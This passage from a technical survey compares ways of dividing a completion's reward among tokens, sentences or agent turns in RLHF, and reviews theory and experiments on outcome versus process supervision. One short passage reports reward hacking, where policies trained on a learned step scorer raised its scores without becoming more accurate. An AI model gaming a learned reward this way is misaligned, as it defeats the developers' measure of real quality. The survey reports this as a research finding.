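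Here the update is too small but still has the right direction. Other divisions can reverse the direction even when their totals are correct. If the shares were 1.2, 0 and −0.2 for the good summary and all zeros for the bad one, PPO would train the model to avoid the verdict that makes the summary good.

The developer can keep both the total and the correct gradient by giving each token a reward that depends only on the text so far, then adding to the last token's reward the difference between the true score and the sum of these rewards. The rewards can come from any source. This is the telescoping split again, with $\Phi$ equal to the sum of the rewards given so far.

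### Learning a division from many scores

Liu and colleagues train a transformer that reads the steps so far and outputs a reward for the latest one. They train it on many trajectories to minimize the squared difference between the sum of these rewards and the final score. To correct for a poor fit, they apply the remaining difference equally to every step, as REINFORCE would.

They tested this on simulated robots that received a reward only at the end of an episode. The learned division raised PPO's score from 266 to 3,217 on a walking task, from 437 to 1,462 on a hopping task, and from 44,673 to 82,579 on a task where a humanoid has to stand up. On the standing task, a simple search method called the cross-entropy method scored higher, at about 96,000.

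These tasks suit the method unusually well because the final reward was the hidden sum of ordinary rewards for each step, so a good division existed. A human preference for one summary over another may have no such structure. The loss also has many perfect solutions. On text, a transformer could fit the score perfectly by outputting 0 until the last token and then the whole score, which wouldn't help assign credit. Any useful division therefore has to come from the network's tendency to learn some solutions rather than others.

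### Local reward models as token rewards

In reinforced token optimization, Zhong and colleagues use the per-token terms of a DPO policy's score as token rewards for PPO. Each term depends only on the text so far.

For a perfectly trained DPO policy, this is another telescoping split. The function $\Phi$ is the penalty-adjusted value from the example of the risky prefix. In the contradictory kettle summary, the choices of $\Phi$ lead to these shares, with $\beta=1$ and the 90% and 50% matching rates from before:

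| $\Phi$ for a prefix | At the prompt | After "recommend" | Opening's share | Closing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Perfect DPO policy | 0.790 | 0.935 | 0.145 | −0.935 |
| Best extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If each prefix is valued by its best extension, no token can receive a positive share, because adding a token can only lower the best achievable score or leave it unchanged.

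A real DPO policy is imperfect, and its token rewards add up to its own score instead of the global model's. The policy being trained then learns from a scorer that often generalizes worse to new wording than the global model does. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, raise this objection to Zhong and colleagues' method and add that it requires more training stages. Adding the difference between the global score and the DPO policy's score to the last token's reward would correct the total, but the individual token rewards would be no more accurate.

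### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing the score more finely isn't always better. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens may mostly spread the noise. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

In the first stage, the program replaces a sentence with alternative versions and records how the score and the sentence's vector representation change. A regression summarizes these changes as a direction that the reward model is sensitive to. A bargaining formula then turns the directions of all the sentences into positive weights $u_i$, and sentence $i$ receives

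$$r_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,r(\xi)$$

Replacing a sentence with another version, instead of blanking it out, gives the reward model an input closer to its training data. But because the weights are positive, every sentence gets a reward with the same sign as the completion's score, as in ABC, so the method cannot reward one sentence and penalize another in the same completion.

In the second stage, a small network sets positive weights for the tokens within each sentence. It trains with the policy, on the same objective. Taken literally, that objective improves when positive credit moves to tokens that already have a high probability, so it does not clearly train the network to find the tokens responsible for the score. In the training code, the weights adjust the completion's advantage and are clipped for stability, so the code only approximates the exact division in the formula.

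The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the method won about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 36.5%. Against SCAR, it won about 48% and lost 43%. The gap with SCAR was smaller when a reward model was the judge, with about 46% wins and 44% losses.

Tests of the individual stages give mixed support to the argument for sentences. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method beat its sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, a slightly larger margin than over ordinary PPO, but beat the token-only version by only about 49% to 42%. The second judge instead put the sentence-only version closer to the full method. Chen and colleagues' main claim is about stability. They report that token-only division was more likely to become unstable early in training under aggressive settings. The full method also moved furthest from the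 reference policy, so part of its higher reward may come from stronger optimization.

### Totals and costs

The methods differ in what they preserve and how much they cost:

| Division | Adds up to the global score | Early shares ignore later text | Can mix praise and blame | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in prefix scores | Yes, minus a prompt constant | Yes | Yes | One pass if the model reads left to right |
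| Equal shares | Yes | No | No | None |
| Attention (ABC) | Yes, if it replaces the final payment | No | No | Almost none |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | Yes | No | Yes | Many reward-model passes per completion |
| Learned regression | Only with a correction | Yes | Yes | Training another model |
| DPO token rewards | No | Yes | Yes | Training a DPO policy, then running it and its reference |
| Sentences, then tokens | Yes in the formula | No | No | Scoring new versions of each sentence |

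The choice of segment largely determines how much compute SCAR needs. On Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter policy, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as segments and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, although the compute required limited Cao and colleagues to one run of the token version. With phrases, SCAR reached a higher reward than the other methods in the same GPU time.

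### Do the gains hold up against a well-tuned baseline?

Equal shares are the most informative baseline because they contain no information about which tokens mattered. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both included them, on the same three kinds of task. The first study reports the average reward during training and the second the average on test prompts afterward:

| Task | Study | Whole score at the end | Equal shares | Study's own method |
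|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Chan and colleagues | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Positive film reviews | Cao and colleagues | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Reddit summaries | Chan and colleagues | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Reddit summaries | Cao and colleagues | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | Chan and colleagues | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Dialogue | Cao and colleagues | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

On dialogue, splitting the score equally among the tokens achieved 86% of ABC's gain. Most of that gain must therefore come from giving rewards earlier rather than from giving more to particular tokens. A judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to ordinary PPO's in 69% of cases, but this test did not include equal splitting, so it can't separate the two effects. On summaries, ABC's lead was within the margin of error.

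Giving reward earlier helps when the final score has little influence on the first tokens, as happens with $\lambda=0.95$ and a poor critic. Raising $\lambda$ may fix this without dividing the score. Chan and colleagues found that ordinary PPO became unstable on reviews of 140 to 160 tokens, while training stayed stable with every divided reward, including equal shares. The ordinary PPO runs that succeeded did about as well as those on shorter reviews. Chan and colleagues say that they did not search settings extensively and that other settings might have made ordinary PPO fail less often. Cao and colleagues do not list $\lambda$ among their published PPO settings.

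The two studies also disagree about the baselines. On film reviews, dividing the score equally among the tokens did worse than giving a single reward at the end in the first study, but better in the second. On dialogue, it did better in the first study and worse in the second. The different measurements could explain some of this, since a method can learn slowly and still end up ahead. But Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks, so the reversals suggest that the baselines are sensitive to details of the training run. For summaries, Cao and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results and switched to Huang and colleagues' code. They also report a spread of 0.00 over five random seeds for several of their averages, which is surprisingly small for reinforcement learning.

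SCAR has the best evidence that it matters how the score is divided, because it beat equal shares on all three tasks by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Its advantage looks smaller when a language model judges the answers. SCAR won 61% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on summaries and 56% on dialogue. Against ABC, it won 60% on summaries and 55% on dialogue. The language model did not compare SCAR with equal shares.

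The PPO baselines in these comparisons also lack the improvements that helped most in other work, such as a critic trained in advance, a separate $\lambda$ for the critic, or several samples per prompt as in RLOO. A fair test would tune $\lambda$ for each method, include RLOO and equal shares, and give every method the same GPU time. Human raters would then compare answers from checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, since a method that optimizes the learned score faster also over-optimizes it sooner.

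## When one score per completion is too little

A developer can collect more feedback instead of trying to extract more from a single score. In outcome supervision, a person or program judges only the finished trajectory, while in process supervision they judge each step, for example by labeling whether a line of a proof is correct.

Step labels take a lot of work because someone has to read and judge every step. Whether they are worth collecting depends on how many more trajectories a learner would need without them. Theorists' answers range from a modest factor to an impossibly large number.

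### What good coverage buys

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the data has good coverage, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the horizon $H$. A polynomial factor, such as $H^2$ or $H^3$, grows far more slowly than an exponential one, such as $2^H$.

Coverage describes how well the collected trajectories represent what a new policy would do. For each state and action, we divide how often the new policy reaches it by how often it appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. If the new policy takes a turn in a maze 40% of the time and that turn appears in 10% of the collected trajectories, the ratio for that turn is 4. The ratio for entire routes is usually much larger. In a maze with 20 two-way junctions and data from random walks, the ratio for a single turn is at most 2, but the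 ratio for a route can reach $2^{20}$, about a million.

The theorem needs only the smaller ratio. It assumes that every step has a hidden reward that depends on the current state and action, and that the data shows only the total. The learner searches for step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, then passes them to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. With totals between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

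$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories, $C$ is the policy's coverage ratio, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails.

Totals are enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel in the data and reappear when a new policy combines the steps differently. The proof rules this out using junctions that many routes pass through. Any route into a junction can be followed by any route out of it, so if the fitted rewards had different errors on different routes in, some of the totals would be wrong too. The fit can still move a constant amount of reward from before the junction to after it, but this doesn't change any route's total.

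### The price of seeing only the total

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data is needed when only total rewards are visible. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total over $H$ steps can reach $H$. Their algorithm needs about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. When every step's reward is visible, the known minimum is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they conclude that seeing only totals adds one factor of $H$.

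The hard case is a chain of $H$ choices between two actions, where the right action gives $\Delta$ more reward than the wrong one, a small difference. The label is a single random draw that equals $H$ with probability equal to the total reward divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise. Correcting one choice raises that probability by only $\Delta/H$, and detecting so small a change takes about $(H/\Delta)^2$ labels. A policy that gets a fixed share of the choices wrong loses reward proportional to $H\Delta$, so the learner must detect differences as small as $\Delta\approx\varepsilon/H$. Substituting this into $(H/\Delta)^2$ gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

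The extra factor looks less serious if we count labels instead of trajectories. Labeling every step of a trajectory takes $H$ judgments, so $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories need $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ judgments, the same order as outcome supervision. If judging a step takes as much work as judging a whole trajectory, step labels reduce the number of trajectories we have to generate but not the work of labeling them.

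Both papers extend their results to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, but the bounds then contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. When one completion is far better than another, labelers almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. In Ren and Xie's setting, the range can grow with the horizon $H$, which would make the factor exponential in $H$. The factor doesn't grow with $H$ if long completions span no wider a range of scores than short ones.

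### When every step has to be right

In many tasks, the total reward isn't a sum of rewards for each step. For example, a proof with one false step fails, however good the other steps are. Ren and Xie call this an all-success objective, and prove that learning it from outcomes can take on the order of $2^H$ trajectories.

A combination lock shows why one score per completion can be too little. A lock with three two-way switches has eight settings, and only one opens it. An outcome label for a wrong setting rules out only that setting. Step labels, which mark each switch as right or wrong, would reveal the whole combination after one try, because a wrong switch has only one other position.

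With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so the chance that at least one of 10,000 random attempts opens the lock is about 1%. The attempts cover individual choices very well, since each position of each switch appears in about half of them, but they almost certainly don't include the one complete trajectory that succeeds.

The lock is so hard because the data comes from random guesses. A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, completes 100 steps without an error with probability

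$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

That is a low success rate for such an accurate policy, but it gives a learner plenty of successes and failures to compare. At 90% accuracy per step, the policy succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, so outcome labels are nearly useless.

If the developer uses step labels to reward the number of correct steps, a policy with 99% accuracy per step averages 99 points out of 100 on a 100-step task but fails the task 63% of the time. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, therefore suggests rewarding correct steps at first and shifting weight toward complete success as the policy improves. Rewarding only complete success from the start would make learning very slow, because at 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the gradient from that reward is only 0.6% as large as the gradient from counting correct steps.

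### How far back a final result can reach

Emadi also studies how later steps hide the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each later step has a 4% chance of switching it from one to the other. After many steps, a solution that started on track is about as likely to end on track as one that started off track.

The measure of how easily we can tell two such groups apart is the chi-squared divergence. Let $\Delta^2$ now stand for its value right after the step in question, and let $\eta$ be the largest fraction of it that survives each later step. In the example, $\eta=(1-2\times0.04)^2\approx0.85$. If the step lies $k$ steps before the end, at most $\eta^k\Delta^2$ is left in the final result, and telling good from bad takes at least about $1/(\eta^k\Delta^2)$ outcomes. Solving for $k$ gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from which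 $n$ outcomes can still distinguish a good step from a bad one:

$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

In an example about a semiconductor production line, $\eta=0.85$, $\Delta^2=0.2$ and $n=10{,}000$:

$$H_{\text{crit}}\approx\frac{\ln 2{,}000}{\ln(1/0.85)}=\frac{7.60}{0.1625}\approx 47$$

The line has 50 stages, so the earliest ones are out of reach. Doubling the number of outcomes extends the horizon by only about four steps, and reaching back 100 steps would take about 57 million outcomes. With $\eta=0.90$, however, the original 10,000 outcomes reach back 72 steps. The horizon therefore depends heavily on $\eta$, which developers of language models rarely know.

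Checking the work partway through takes far fewer trajectories than relying on final results alone. Judging the first of 50 steps from the end result takes at least about 17,000 trajectories. With one check at the midpoint, no step is more than 25 steps from the next check, and the minimum falls to about 290. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best when information fades at a constant rate. When the rate varies, the checks should be closer together where information fades fastest.

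The critical horizon measures what a learner can detect, not how much performance it loses when it misses something. In this example, if a policy succeeds about half the time, a good step 47 steps before the end raises its chance of success by only about half a percentage point. Getting one such step wrong does little harm if the later steps stay the same. The loss matters more when many early steps have small effects that add up, or when an improved policy would build on a good start in its later steps.

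Emadi argues that this limit causes the weak critics seen in PPO. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yuan and colleagues greatly improved PPO's results on long solutions by training the critic first and changing its targets.

### Which assumptions fit a learned score

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they assume different things about the final score and the data:

| Result | What the final score depends on | Trajectories needed |
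|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of hidden step rewards | Polynomial in $H$, times coverage |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Sum of hidden step rewards | About $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, times coverage |
| Ren and Xie, all-success | Whether every step succeeds | Up to order $2^H$ |
| Emadi | The condition of the work at the end | At least order $(1/\eta)^k$ for a step $k$ before the end |

A global reward model's score need not come from hidden step rewards. In the kettle example, no fixed scores for the two verdicts add up to the right totals. If we treat the whole prefix as the state, the end-of-sequence rule gives step rewards that do add up correctly. But only one trajectory leads to each full prefix, so covering the final state means covering the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for DPO on text, where their coverage ratio essentially becomes the ratio for whole trajectories.

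The lock involves the same choice, and neither definition of the state removes the difficulty. If the state records only which switch comes next, the coverage ratio is 2 but the score is not a sum. If the state also records the earlier switches, the score is a sum but the coverage ratio is $2^H$.

Training a language model has an advantage over random guessing, because it starts from a policy that already writes sensible text and often keeps the policy close to that starting point. With a reference penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy can make a completion at most $e^{\text{range}/\beta}$ times as probable as the reference model does, where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For scores between 0 and 2 and $\beta=0.5$, the limit is $e^4$, or about 55, however long the completion is. So the reference model's samples cover this policy reasonably well, but the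 policy also can't learn to produce something the reference model almost never writes.

The critical horizon also applies better to some scores than to others. When a program checks only the final answer, the first step can affect the score only through that answer, as in Emadi's model. A global reward model takes the entire completion as input. If a summary opens with an insult, the insult is still in the input 500 tokens later and can still lower the score, so its effect needn't fade. Many other things in a long completion also affect the score, which makes the insult's effect harder to isolate, but that noise grows far more slowly than an exponential.

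These theorems also concern trajectories collected in advance. Online training generates new trajectories as the policy improves, so a few early successes can lead to many more, but it still needs those first few.

### Experiments on reasoning

In an early comparison on school mathematics problems, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that training on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as training on steps, but more of those answers came from faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for the steps of solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on outcomes.

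More recent work shows where outcome feedback runs out. When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, a group baseline gives each of them an advantage of zero. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, counted how often this happens with two Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Training problems | All samples wrong, before training | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
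| 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

On the harder set, the policy learned nothing from outcome feedback on about four in five prompts. Increasing the group size reduces this problem only slowly. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all eight attempts in a group will fail 92% of the time.

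Agrawal and colleagues use a learned step scorer only for these prompts and rely on the answer checker alone when some samples succeed. They report that this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. They restrict the step scorer because it is easy to exploit. When they trained policies on its combined scores alone, those scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The scorer was also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions.

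They credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the average for the group. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.5, the first step gets 5 and the last gets 0.5, so training would favor the early steps even though all ten were equally good. Longer solutions also get larger sums. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists overlong reasoning among the general risks of step feedback.

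A global reward model seldom gives every completion in a group exactly the same score, so updates rarely vanish in this way. This helps only if the differences in score reflect differences in quality. If all eight completions are bad in ways the reward model can't distinguish, its scores rank them by noise.

### Getting step labels from outcomes

A developer may be able to get step judgments without buying step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TIPS, which trains a language model as a judge. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that last prediction. If checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, training should improve the checking too.

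On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, this raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 using 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. A seven-billion-parameter scorer trained on human step labels reached 56.5, although it started from an older model. ImplicitPRM, which takes step scores from a local reward model trained on outcomes, reached only 41.5 with 197,000 solutions.

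The written reasoning was essential. When Fan and colleagues trained a similar model to output labels without reasoning first, its step checking improved by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. A standard global reward model outputs its score without writing anything, so we should not expect it to learn step checking this way.

The method can also fail while its outcome predictions look good. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, outcome accuracy rose quickly while step checking peaked early and then got worse. The model may have learned to recognize wrong solutions without locating their errors.

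Better step checking also barely helped the judge choose among finished answers. When picking the best of eight solutions, the trained judge was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model before training. Fan and colleagues did not use the step labels to train a policy, so whether the labels would improve credit assignment remains untested.

### Feedback on an agent's turns

The case for feedback along the way is stronger for agents because their completions are longer. Zhang puts a solution to an easy school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems at about 23,000 on average. In one software repair setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A turn is one action, such as a search or a command, and its result, and is a natural unit for feedback.

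Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reward the turns of agents that answer questions by searching through documents. After each turn, a frozen language model computes how probable the correct answer is, given everything found so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after turn $k$, plus a small constant. The next turn earns

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

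Halving the remaining gap earns $\log 2=0.69$, whatever the gap's size. A useless search earns about 0, and one that widens the gap earns a negative reward. These rewards add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$ over $T$ turns, so the agent gains nothing by adding unnecessary searches. In practice, the method also passes back some reward from the next two turns, because a search may help only once the agent opens a document it found. It then adds the turn's credit to the usual advantage from the final answer.

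Tao and colleagues trained agents with the same tools, data and final reward, and averaged their accuracy over four search benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Outcome only (GSPO, a variant of GRPO) | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Outcome and turns (TRACE) | 34.0 | 38.1 |

Turn rewards scored about five points higher than the better outcome-only method in each column, but most of the improvement came from outcome feedback alone. TongyiDS-30B-A3B, an agent with a different training process, averaged 58.4, so a developer may gain more from other changes than from better credit assignment.

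The turn rewards also needed careful tuning. On one benchmark, the smaller model scored 30.0 when trained on outcomes alone and 35.6 with the best weight on turn rewards, but only 31.1 with the largest weight tried. Passing reward back over too many turns lowered the score to 28.9, which is worse than training on outcomes alone. These comparisons use single training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

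TRACE needs no human step labels, but it needs a short correct answer, which provides information that a success label alone does not. A developer using a global reward model to judge essays or advice has no such answer to measure progress against.

An agent's steps are also harder to judge than a proof's. TIPS improved average accuracy at finding an agent's first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues point out that agents often fail because they didn't take a necessary action or gather enough evidence, so there is no wrong step to label.

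Sometimes an agent's log doesn't contain enough information to assign credit. Zhang proves that even the sign of an action's effect can be impossible to determine from text. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever it is down and never otherwise, the log doesn't record whether it was down, and every task succeeds. Perhaps the tasks with restarts would have failed without them. Or perhaps they would have succeeded anyway, and a restart would have made the other tasks fail. The log would be the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, the developer has to restore the server to its earlier condition and try the other action.

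### When to pay for step feedback

It is reasonable to start with one score per completion and add step feedback when the current policy rarely succeeds. A developer can test this by sampling 8 to 16 completions for each of a few hundred prompts. If most prompts yield both good and bad completions, the policy can learn from the final score, and a better baseline or critic is more likely to improve it than step feedback. If most prompts yield only failures, more samples will help slowly, and easier prompts or a few intermediate checks are better options.

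Step feedback is also worth collecting when the steps themselves matter. A wrong derivation that reaches the right answer is unacceptable in a textbook, and checking the answer won't catch it. In long tasks, a few checks at natural milestones, such as whether a program compiles, may provide most of the benefit with much less effort than labeling every step.

The form of the step reward matters as much as its accuracy. Rewarding each step with the change in expected score leaves the best policy unchanged, as any telescoping split does. Jia and colleagues prove that using the expected score itself (the step's Q-value) as the reward can change the best policy. Suppose a safe first step leads to a score of 0.6 whatever happens next. A harder first step leads to a score of 1 if the third and last step is right and 0 otherwise, and the current policy gets that last step right 10% of the time. Rewarding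 each step with the expected score gives the safe route $0.6+0.6+0.6=1.8$ and the successful harder route $0.1+0.1+1=1.2$, so training would favor the worse route. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general condition, which is that every action that maximizes the step rewards must also maximize the final outcome.

The sampling test can mislead when the score is learned, because a reward model may give varied scores to completions that are all poor. People should therefore read some of the highest-scoring completions before the developer decides that the policy is succeeding. The rule also doesn't help when quality can only be judged across the whole text. In the kettle summary, for example, paying for a label on each sentence wouldn't show which verdict was at fault.
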